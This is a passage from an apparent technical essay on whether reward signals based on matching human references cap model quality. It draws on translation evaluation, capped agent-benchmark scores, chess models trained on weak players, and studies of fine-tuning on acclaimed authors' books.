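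References are changing too. For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that one language-model judge gave corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and human translations from scratch 13.3. The paper offers two explanations: the corrected versions may be more polished, or the judge may favour translations that stay close to the structure of the source. If the corrected versions really are better, a person working with a model can produce better references than either could alone, and the ceiling rises as the model improves, for as long as the editor can still find something to correct.

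### What the reward does to a model that is ahead

Suppose a judge gives 1 to a translation that matches the reference and 0 to any other. A policy can translate a sentence in three ways: a faulty translation (quality 4), one that matches the reference (quality 7), and a better one (quality 9). A weak policy writes these 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, for an average quality of 5.1. A strong policy writes them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time, for an average of 8.1.

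As in the previous section, training changes each probability by its current value times its reward's margin over the average, so average quality changes at the rate

Σ π(a) q(a) [r(a) − r̄],

where q(a) is the quality of translation a, r(a) its reward and r̄ the average reward. This sum is the covariance of quality and reward, which is positive when the better outputs also tend to earn more. In the example it comes to 0.2 × (7 − average quality), which is +0.38 for the weak policy and −0.22 for the strong one. The same reward therefore improves the weak policy and makes the strong one worse, drawing both towards 7.

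A graded similarity score behaves similarly. Training on it raises quality as long as outputs closer to the reference tend to be better. This condition usually holds for a weak model, because most of its departures from the reference are mistakes. As the model improves, more of its departures are improvements, and the condition begins to fail. This can happen on some texts long before others. Based on the 2025 grades, Gemini 2.5 Pro might have gained from matching the Icelandic references and lost from matching the Russian ones. A trainer could leave out the references that the model already beats, but would need a reliable way to identify them.

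In translation, the source text might provide a check on the reference, as the picture does in Lu and colleagues' captioning method. Kim and colleagues tested whether metrics that use both the source and a reference can detect errors in the reference. They replaced names in correct references with other names and scored the same translations again. With the two most robust metrics, XCOMET and MetricX, the score went up in 27% and 23% of these passages, respectively. Access to the source was evidently not enough to correct for a bad reference.

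Discarding references also has a drawback. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models ranked whole translation systems well, but metrics that use a reference did better on single passages, which are what a reward has to score.

### Programs and contests

Some programming tasks are scored with a number, such as running time or contest points, so a system's result can be compared directly with its reference. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored existing results from several such benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, 48% of the models' runs beat the median human contestant. On SWE-fficiency, where the task is to speed up existing software, 36% beat the expert's own improvement. On MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions,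 only 11% scored above the gold-medal standard. Within programming, too, how models compare with the reference depends on the task and on how good the reference is.

Dong, Zhan and Hu then examined what happens when a score is capped at the reference. Under the official ALE-Bench score, the ten best models fall into three tiers that differ by more than chance. All ten fall into a single tier when each run is graded only as a pass or a fail against the median human, and also when runs earn partial credit up to the human's score but no more. Giving credit above the human's score restores all three tiers.

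Their replacement score is

s = log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀),

where J is the run's result, J₀ a baseline and J₁ the reference result. It is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference. A run that goes twice as far as the reference on this logarithmic scale earns 2, and the score stops at 3 so that no single task dominates the average.

A rerun of tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, shows that a cap on scores can hide large differences in performance. One task was to speed up a financial calculation. Every run by three leading models passed, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, while the other two models' was 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution's. Across the rerun tasks, 69% of passing runs beat the reference.

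If a trainer used such a capped score as a reward, all the runs in a group could get 1, and GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. A reconstruction reward is worse for a strong model, because it drops when the output is better than the reference as well as when it is worse. The 10.9-fold speedup gets the same reward as the 1.3-fold one under a cap, but it could get a lower one if the reward were for resembling the reference solution.

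A stronger reference makes the best models easier to tell apart but the weaker ones harder. When Dong, Zhan and Hu raised the ALE-Bench pass mark to the contest winner's score, the newer models separated into two tiers, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on every task. Giving extra credit for beating the reference also helped little where few runs did so. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring already separated the best models into four tiers, and the score with extra credit reduced these to three.

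### Fiction

The ceiling argument is weaker for fiction, because models appear to be further below the authors they learn from. Readers in Gurung and Lapata's trials preferred the real chapters, which fits this, though results from such small models are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. In an experiment covered in a later section, experts preferred the work of professional writers to that of prompted commercial models, but fine-tuning on a single author's books reversed the preference.

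A story has no source text to check it against and no running time to measure, so these comparisons depend on readers' votes. A vote shows which of two passages a reader preferred, but not whether the reader was responding to the plot, the sentences or just the fluency. A preference for one short passage is also weak evidence of whether a novel holds together. Readers differ in what they notice, so writing teachers and casual readers can reach different verdicts on the same pair. Replacing the readers with an automatic judge introduces the bias towards fluent model prose that *Aligning Autoresearch* found, which could make a model seem to have surpassed published authors when it had not.

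Counting errors doesn't solve the problem. Literary texts received the highest grades of any kind of text in the 2025 translation competition. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that graders who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that has none but loses the author's voice. The Serbian entries provide some evidence for this. A researcher with experience of human translation regraded 40 documents, marking unusually natural phrasing as well as errors. GemTrans, which had finished in the middle of the official ranking, had the most such phrasing, at 5.7% of its words, compared with 4.2% in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GemTrans also had errors in 9.6% of its words, which error counting penalises without crediting the good phrasing.

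If the experts are right about prompted models, most differences between a model's chapter and a published one are still faults in the model's chapter. A reconstruction reward based on published novels would then raise quality on average, even though it would penalise the occasional passage that was better than the author's.

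## How imitation can outperform the individual authors it copies

A model trained to match a collection of text is usually imitating many people. If those people make different mistakes, their most common answer can be right more often than any one of them is.

Suppose many authors answer the same long list of questions. On 80% of the questions, 60% of authors are right. On the other 20%, 40% are right and the rest all give the same wrong answer. The average author scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. A model that gives each answer as often as the authors do also scores 56%. A model that always gives the most common answer gets every question in the first group right and every question in the second wrong, so it scores 80%.

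Whether 80% beats every author depends on how knowledge is spread among them. If they all know about the same amount, each scores close to 56% and the model beats them all. If a few know nearly everything, the model still loses to those few. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four standards for calling a machine superhuman: its error could be smaller than that of the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person, or the best person on each question. The weakest standard is the only one the model in the example clearly meets. It fails the strictest because every question had at least one author who got it right.

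### Low temperature as a vote

A model that has learned the authors' proportions can move towards their most common answer without further training. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model picks from its probabilities. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 1 the model samples from what it learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest option. If each question in the example has only one wrong answer in circulation, the scores are:

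| Temperature | Right on the 80% | Right on the 20% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The overall score rises while the score on the shared error falls to nothing.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their setting, a randomly chosen expert answers each question, and a learner with unlimited data minimises the ordinary pretraining loss. The learner ends up with the average of the experts' distributions,

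f(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x),

where k is the number of experts and fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' expected scores, and an average can't exceed its largest member. At temperature 1, therefore, the model never beats the best expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does so at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, always choosing the likeliest answer would beat the best expert.

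The proof is short because sampling at a very low temperature is nearly the same as always choosing the most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues analyse a case in which each expert knows one part of a field and guesses at random elsewhere. With ten experts, ten equal parts and 30 possible answers to each question, each expert answers about 13% of questions correctly. On any question, the nine who guess spread their answers evenly, so each wrong answer has a probability of 3% and the right one has 13%. A model that always picks the most likely answer is therefore right every time. This result depends on the guesses being random, because if the nine shared a misconception, their wrong answer would be the most likely one.

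### Chess models trained on weak players

Chess can be used to test this because players have numerical ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, keeping only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models predicted the record of a game one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

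At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At temperature 1 they did not exceed their caps, as the theorem predicts. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from 100 games by the 1000-cap model and compared its choices at the two temperatures. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time at the low temperature and 22.6% at the higher one. This is consistent with weak players mostly playing reasonable moves and occasionally making different blunders, which a vote among them would remove.

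They attribute the 1500-cap model's result to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to compare, players rated below 1000 varied their moves most, players below 1300 less, and players below 1500 least. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Three data points can't establish this explanation, and most of the positions came from openings and endgames.

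The games a model learns from seem to matter more here than its size. In *CHSM8* (2026), a new chess model outperformed the 1500-cap model by 363 rating points over 200 games, but outperformed Chess-GPT by only 166. Chess-GPT is about the same size as the 1500-cap model and reads games in the same format, but its training games had no such cap. The two models' training differed in other ways too, but the results count against the idea that a network this small can't play much better than 1500 without seeing the board.

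The effect also extends past a rating of 1500. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks that are given the board position, each trained on players in a narrow band of ratings between 1100 and 1900. All nine play above their band, though the announcement doesn't give the margin. They compare playing the weakest network to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes average out. The committee still blunders when its members agree on the wrong move. In one position, for example, the networks trained on players below about 1500 predict a tempting but wrong pawn move.

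### When authors know different things

Voting gives every author equal weight, but people write more about some subjects than others. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the cancelling of errors skill denoising, and describe two other ways a model can outperform individual authors. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the people who know that subject would. In skill generalization, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer.

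They tested all three with an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated experts each held some true and some false beliefs about this world and wrote paragraphs about it. A model trained on the paragraphs then had to complete the true facts.

For denoising, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at low temperature, but stayed close to the experts' accuracy at temperature 1. The gain was smaller with fewer experts, because their random errors weren't spread out enough for the correct answer to be clearly the most common.

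Skill selection can work even at temperature 1. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 50%. If each field's experts write 90% of the texts about it, a model that copies the proportions scores 90%. The earlier theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. For two authors a and b, Abreu and colleagues derive the condition

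E[(r(a) − r(b)) (g(a) − g(b))] > 0,

where r is how well an author does on a question, g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that author, and E is the average over test questions. The author who knows more about a question must tend to be the one who writes about it.

In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues varied how strongly experts kept to what they knew. The more the experts did so, the more accurate the model became. With enough experts, it was almost perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. However, the experts' false beliefs appear to have been random here too, so the experiment doesn't show how well selection overcomes a popular misconception.

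In the 56% example, 40% of authors are right on the hard questions and 60% share an error. If the authors who are right write about these questions more than 1.5 times as often as the others, most of the texts are right and the model's score rises from 80% to 100%. But Cunningham points out that the people who write most about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience may know least, and notes that GPT-4, when asked in 2023 about people born under Virgo, listed their supposed traits as facts.

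Skill generalization is the hardest. One expert might know where a person died, and another might know who governs that place. The model has to name the governor of the place where the person died, which neither expert could do alone. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts, plus 80,000 examples of such combinations in which one expert knew both facts. On new combinations that needed facts from two experts, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut that, in this example, would ignore the person and name whoever appears most often as a governor. More varied phrasing of the facts raised accuracy to 37%. Having the model write out the intermediate place before answering raised accuracy to over 60%, because each step then needs only a fact that some expert knows.

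Abreu and colleagues also argue that a learner biased toward simple solutions should generalize, combining facts once the examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of learning to combine them. Their 80,000 examples outnumbered the 54,500 facts by a wide margin, yet the model mostly failed without the intermediate step. Real training evidently does not follow this idealized bias closely.

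### What a matching reward adds

An exact-match reward is highest for the author's most probable text, as shown in an earlier section. With many authors, it therefore trains the policy to give the most common answer, as low temperature does for a model that copies the proportions of their answers. In the 56% example, this raises the policy's accuracy from 56% to 80% and earns an average reward of 0.60. Answering every question correctly earns only 0.56, because the correct answers to the hard questions match fewer authors, so the reward penalises the policy for improving beyond 80%.

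In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) measured a similar effect on mathematics problems. The reference answers were correct, so the errors came from the model being trained. Training a small Qwen model with GRPO and a reward for matching the reference raised its accuracy at temperature 1 from 38.8% to 51.4%. Without this training, lowering the model's temperature to 0.6 gave 51.5%, so most of the improvement came from giving the most likely answers more often. The share of problems on which the model could produce the right answer but more often produced a wrong one rose from 15.6% to 16.8%.

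Fan explains this by splitting the reward in two. If q(a) is the probability that the policy gives answer a, the expected reward equals

½ × Brier score + ½ Σ q(a)².

The Brier score is highest when the policy's probabilities match the true ones. The other term is half the chance that two attempts give the same answer, so it rises as the policy becomes more consistent, even if its answers are wrong. Fan proposes leaving this term out for about the first 80% of training, then bringing it back. In a simulation, this kept correct minority answers from disappearing, whereas ordinary GRPO lost them on 21% of the problems where they had been in the minority.

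Preserving minority answers matters because a user can change the temperature but can't easily undo training. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that a higher temperature made an untuned model's play in simple games more varied, but did little for a model whose play had narrowed during fine-tuning. A trainer who wants the 80% score could instead reward the log-likelihood of the references, which preserves the proportions in which the authors gave each answer. The trainer could then lower the temperature only after training, when the model answers.

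A vote doesn't have to count everyone equally either. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a model on labels from many people while estimating how reliable each person is. If person i has reliability βᵢ and there are K possible labels, the method gives label y the probability

βᵢ P(y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K,

where P(y) is the model's own prediction. Labels from someone with a reliability near 0 then barely affect the model. On Wikipedia comments marked as personal attacks or not, with equal numbers of the most and least accurate workers, the method reached 93.5% accuracy. Training on the majority label reached 84.9%. Where the workers were equally good, it brought no benefit.

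The new method can also work when the majority is wrong. In a simulation with two-choice questions, one person was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. The largest model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, 76% with the new method, and 78% when trained on correct labels. The labels alone favour the two unreliable people, so the model probably identified the reliable one from what it had learned before this training. The method is harder to apply to essays, because its formula assumes that an unreliable person picks labels at random, and weak essays are far from random.

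### Whether the reply works for essays

The strongest results above come from tasks where a single move or short answer can be right. No two authors write the same essay, so there is no majority version to find. Even if the most likely token at each point has a probability of 0.9, the most likely 1,000-token text has a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁶.

This alone doesn't defeat the reply, because almost all chess games are unique after about the fifteenth move and the vote still helped there. A network can learn from similar positions and improve each move separately. The same applies to parts of an essay. If most authors spell a name correctly and get a date right, low temperature will remove the occasional error even from a new essay.

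The main argument of an essay is different, because the choice of one word affects which conclusions can follow. Suppose 100 authors write the last paragraph of the road-pricing essay. Fifty-five begin with "But" and split evenly among five conclusions, 11 each. The other 45 begin with "This" and all propose better buses, which makes buses the most common conclusion. A model that picks the most likely word at each step begins with "But" and ends with a conclusion that only 11 authors hold. A reward for matching the author's meaning would favour buses, so on long texts low temperature and a matching reward can produce different results.

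Always choosing the likeliest token also tends to make models repeat themselves. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) reports a small test with a simple story-writing model and three prompts. When the model always chose the likeliest token, 64% of short stretches of text repeated something earlier in the same sample, compared with 4% at a temperature of 0.5. Fan notes that reasoning models often get stuck in similar loops. The setting that works best for a chess move can therefore make a long text repetitive, while a higher temperature cancels fewer errors.

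Even without repetition, the most typical passage may be dull. An author's unusual choices include the good ones, whereas weak chess players' unusual moves are mostly mistakes. Suppose that, of 100 authors describing rush-hour traffic, 20 write "bumper to bumper" and each of the others uses a different image. The cliché wins the vote even though 80 authors avoided it. For the same reason, ending D, the exemption for low earners that costs the city little, would lose the vote if only a few authors had thought of it.

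Skill selection suits essays better because it doesn't depend on most authors agreeing or on sampling at a low temperature. But on any given subject, selection alone can't make a model better than the people who write about it.

### How much of the ceiling remains

These results refute the claim that a model trained by imitation can perform no better than the individual authors it copies. The chess models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached higher ratings than any player they learned from, and Abreu and colleagues' models contained far more knowledge than any of the experts. The claim fails most clearly where answers are right or wrong and authors either err independently or write mainly about what they know.

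A weaker limit remains, set by what all the authors together could do. Denoising and selection can produce a game or an essay that nobody has written, but each choice in it is one that some author might have made. Zhang and colleagues state that their results offer no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not. Generalization does go beyond what any single author knows, but in Abreu and colleagues' experiments it worked poorly unless the model could spell out the steps.

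A model that imitates weak authors may still be able to do better. Maia-2, a successor to the Maia networks, predicts the moves of chess players at whatever rating the user selects. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions in which it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy at every rating. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns that state into a move, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So the network had the information it needed for the better move even when it predicted the worse one. But it had also trained on strong players' games, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have learned as much from weak players' games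 alone.

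## Choosing references from exceptional writers

Even if a model can do no better than its references, a trainer can choose which references to use. If the trainer had the model reconstruct passages only from outstanding essays, the ceiling would be above the level of nearly everyone who writes essays, and most users would be content with that. This reply accepts that there is a ceiling and tries to raise it. How far it succeeds depends on how reliably the trainer can identify outstanding writers and on what the trainer loses by discarding everyone else's writing.

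### How far selection raises the limit

Suppose authors' quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the average author. If a trainer keeps the best share α of authors, their average quality is

φ(z)/α,

where z is the cut-off and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. For the top 1%, the cut-off is 2.33 and the height is 0.0267, so the average is 2.67. A model that matched this average would write better than 99.6% of authors.

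The trainer can't observe quality directly, though, and must use a score such as prizes, sales or a judge's ratings. If the score is also normally distributed and has a correlation of r with true quality, the average quality of the selected authors falls to r φ(z)/α. With a correlation of 0.5, the top 1% by score are on average only 1.33 standard deviations better than the average author, which is better than 91% of authors.

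| Share of authors kept | Correlation 1 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.13 | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.69 | 1.68 |

A more accurate score can help more than a stricter cut-off. Keeping the top 10% with a correlation of 0.8 gives a slightly higher average than keeping the top 1% with a correlation of 0.5, and it leaves ten times as many authors to learn from.

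The selected authors also vary widely around their average. With a correlation of 0.5, only about 13% of the authors in the selected 1% belong to the best 1%, and roughly one in 15 is worse than the average author. A log-likelihood reward is highest when the policy imitates all the selected authors in proportion to their share of the references, so the trainer's selection mistakes carry over into the model.

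Choosing only exceptional writers may also reduce the benefit of imitating many people at once. The chess model that learned from players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them, possibly because stronger players vary their moves less. If good writers also resemble each other more than weak ones do, a model has less to gain from combining their choices.

### A test with fifty admired authors

The closest test of this reply comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Five doctoral students of English literature helped choose 50 acclaimed authors, eight of them Nobel laureates, and 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes imitated them. For each excerpt, the writer received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a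 summary of another passage, then wrote that passage in up to 450 words as the author might have. Three writers imitated each author, with no time limit, which gave 150 human excerpts.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first did the same task from the same instructions. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to write the passage from its summary. The training data excluded the passage that the model had to write in the test.

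The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Readers saw only the two excerpts when judging writing quality, but also saw the author's original when judging stylistic fidelity. The study collected 10,920 judgments.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the model's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio above 1 favours the model. Because readers had to choose one of two excerpts, the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the model's excerpt, which makes preferences look stronger than they were. The table therefore also gives the approximate share of comparisons in which readers chose the model's excerpt.

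| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Experts, stylistic fidelity | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, stylistic fidelity | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both style and writing quality, though the result was much clearer for style. The experts only modestly preferred the fine-tuned models' writing quality. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to winning between about 52% and 63% of comparisons.

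In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report the same experts' choices by majority vote among the three who judged each pair. The majority preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs with prompted models and the model's excerpt in 62% of pairs with fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning improved the writing partly by removing bad habits. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned models'. Among prompted excerpts, experts were much less likely to choose those with high detection scores, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer explained a significant share. Fine-tuning on ordinary published novels might have removed the same habits. All the fine-tuned models were trained on acclaimed authors, so the study can't show how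 much of the improvement depended on using exceptional writers and how much would have come from training on any books.

### What the comparison leaves open

The study compared the models' imitations with imitations by trained writers, not with the original authors' work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that they didn't use the original passages because readers might have recognised them or found them online. Accounts of the study sometimes miss this, as when the introduction to Lit Hub's podcast conversation *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* says that students preferred the imitations to "the writers themselves". The study found that a model trained on a famous author's books could imitate that author better than talented younger writers could. It doesn't show that the model reached the level of its references, so it can't show whether that level is a limit.

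The study also used supervised fine-tuning rather than a reconstruction reward. The two are equivalent only when the reward is log-likelihood and the model produces no reasoning trace, so the study provides no evidence on whether rewarding a model for reasoning its way to an exceptional author's passage would work better or worse.

The writers and models also worked from summaries that gave the original author's events for each passage. The comparison therefore tested how well they could put another person's material into words over about a page. An exceptional essayist's main strength may be choosing which objection to answer, and the study didn't test that kind of choice.

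The fine-tuned results rest on only 30 model excerpts, each compared with three human ones. The statistical analysis accounted for each reader judging many pairs, but that adjustment doesn't show how much the results would have changed with a different 30 excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues also helped the models by generating a new excerpt in the rare cases where the first one copied the original or left out part of the summary, and then using GPT-4o to correct errors and awkward phrasing.

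Two less formal tests did compare a model's writing with the original authors' own. The novelist Vauhini Vara persuaded Chakrabarty to let her enter passages from a novel she had not yet published in a competition with a model fine-tuned on her work. In the conversation on Lit Hub, she says that the novelist Karan Mahajan, a friend who had known her writing for decades, could not tell her passages from the model's. Vara had deliberately included some passages she thought might pass for AI, which made the test harder than one with typical passages.

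The other was a *New York Times* quiz in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI's passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* explains that Claude Opus 4.5 received each human passage and wrote its own version. Readers split evenly over a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. Claude wrote in its own voice, so the quiz suggests a newer model can do well with general readers without training on a particular author's books. As in the larger study, though, the human author supplied the content.

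### Learning from fewer texts

Exceptional texts are rare by definition. If a trainer keeps 1% of a collection, the model must either train for much less time or see the same texts repeatedly, which encourages it to memorise them.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports how strict selection affects pretraining. The researchers applied five filters to about 670 million tokens of raw web text, and the strictest kept 2.1%. Models trained with little computing power did better on the filtered text. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five filtered collections. Larger models also gained from extra documents whose words were in random order.

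These results measure how well a model predicts other texts, not how well it writes. The filters also checked for things like common English words and repeated lines, and the strictest added a general quality classifier, so none resembles an editor choosing great essays. Still, the experiments show that a large model can learn something useful from text that a careful curator would throw away.

How much repetition is harmful depends on how much text is left after filtering. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), 32 passes over strictly filtered text did worse than one pass over the unfiltered text, and a milder filter with fewer repetitions would probably have beaten both. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), by contrast, small German models did better with 3.6 passes over selected text than with one pass over a more varied collection. The selected text was still 28 billion tokens,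 far more than any novelist has written.

Reconstruction training normally starts from a pretrained model, so discarding a text at this stage doesn't undo what the model learned from it in pretraining. A small collection is therefore less of a problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on only two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami, making one to three passes over each author's books. Across the 30 authors, they found almost no relation between the amount of text and readers' preference for the model's writing. Small collections can still lead to overfitting, as Gurung and Lapata found with plain fine-tuning on their collection of novels.

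Fewer references also cover fewer subjects. A model that trains on one novelist's scenes gets no practice in answering objections to road pricing. A trainer who wants a model to write well on many subjects has to find exceptional writers in each, and people who can recognise an outstanding novel may not be able to recognise outstanding writing about soil chemistry.

### Disagreement, luck and fashion

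The selection arithmetic assumes that the score measures a single true quality. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, experts strongly preferred the trained writers' excerpts to those from the prompted models, while general readers preferred the models' excerpts. A trainer who chose references by asking general readers would have kept more of the excerpts that the experts rejected.

Readers within each group disagreed too. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, general readers' agreement about quality was 0.08 for the prompted excerpts and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones. The experts' agreement was 0.41 and 0.67.

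Asking more people reduces this kind of noise. If any two readers' ratings have a correlation of ρ, the average of n readers' ratings has a correlation of

√[nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

with the average of a very large panel. In the 2025 translation competition, graders' scores for English to Chinese had a correlation of 0.23. At that level, one grader's scores have a correlation of 0.48 with the large panel's, close to the 0.5 in the example above. Ten graders would raise it to 0.87. But a larger panel only measures its members' shared taste more accurately. If general readers and experts want different things from a story, no number of general readers will find the stories that experts admire.

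Reputation is easier to use than a panel, but it also reflects luck, publicity and the taste of the time. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly during Herman Melville's life and became a classic only in the twentieth century. If the correlation between reputation and quality is 0.5, quality explains a quarter of the variation in reputation. If other influences, such as luck and fashion, explain the rest, the top 1% of authors by reputation are on average 1.33 standard deviations above the mean in quality but 2.31 above it in those other influences combined.

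Luck does little direct harm to training, because an influential review or a well-timed film adaptation doesn't change the text. Fashion matters more because it affects which styles are selected. If the critics of a period favor bleak, clipped sentences, a collection of prize-winners will be full of them, and a reconstruction reward will train the policy to write them. Averaging over the selected authors won't remove the habit, because they share it.

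### The drafts that readers never see

A finished text leaves out the versions its author rejected. Suppose a writer drafted five last paragraphs for the road-pricing essay and published the best. If the drafts' quality varied independently along a normal curve and the writer judged them correctly, the published paragraph would on average be 1.16 standard deviations better than their average draft. Much of the reference's quality would then come from the writer's judgment in choosing among drafts, which the reference doesn't show.

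A policy that writes a reasoning trace could learn to draft and compare for itself, since the reward doesn't require it to follow the author's route. But the reward can strengthen such reasoning only if the policy already produces it sometimes and it leads to the right ending. Better references don't make this more likely, and may make it less likely if exceptional writers reach conclusions that the policy rarely finds. This resembles Wei's point that copying successful people fails when their success depends on strengths that the imitator lacks.

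### Famous texts that the model has already read

The most admired books are among the most likely to be in a model's pretraining data. If a book is in that data, a policy can recover a hidden passage from memory without working out anything about the text.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries into passages, much as Chakrabarty and colleagues had done. The models then reproduced long stretches of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including books by unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised the books in pretraining and that fine-tuning on human-written literature made the memorised text accessible.

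The models recalled popular books best. The number of ratings a book had on Goodreads had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how much of it the models could reproduce. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) likewise reports that Meta's Llama models from version 3 onwards had memorised large parts of some popular books. Choosing references by fame therefore tends to select the texts on which a reconstruction reward is least informative.

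The effect of memorisation on training depends on the reward. With exact match or a judge of meaning, the policy learns nothing if all eight attempts at a famous passage succeed through recall. If only three succeed, training strengthens whatever helped the recall. When the reward is based on a frozen generator's perplexity, a plan can help little with a text the generator has memorised. If the generator already gives each token of a chapter a probability of 0.99, even a perfect plan can lower the perplexity by only 1%, and Gurung and Lapata's method gives the full reward only for a reduction of more than 2%.

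Memorization may also have helped in the fine-tuning study, because the test passages could already have been in GPT-4o's training data before Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned it. They checked that no excerpt copied the original word for word and found little overlap in wording. This rules out plain copying, but a model might still reproduce a memorized image or the order of events in a scene using different words.

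A trainer can avoid the problem by using unpublished texts, as in Vara's test, or texts published after the model's pretraining cutoff. But new texts have had less time to acquire a reputation, so the trainer has to judge them with a less accurate score, which lowers the correlation and the limit in the arithmetic above. Prize-winning texts can also help a trainer work out criteria for judging new ones, as a later section explains.

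### Labelling texts by quality

A trainer can label every text by quality, train on all of them, and ask for the highest label when using the model, instead of discarding weaker texts. The model then learns what text of each quality looks like and keeps whatever knowledge the weaker texts contain.

The road-pricing endings show what this could achieve. The author writes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose a judge would label A "high" 90% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. The share of endings that get the label is then 0.09 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.33. A model that has learned the proportions exactly and is asked for "high" will therefore write A 27% of the time, B 61% and C 12%. Its endings will have an average quality of about 7.3, compared with 5.7 without a label. The model will still never write D, the exemption for low earners, because the author never does.

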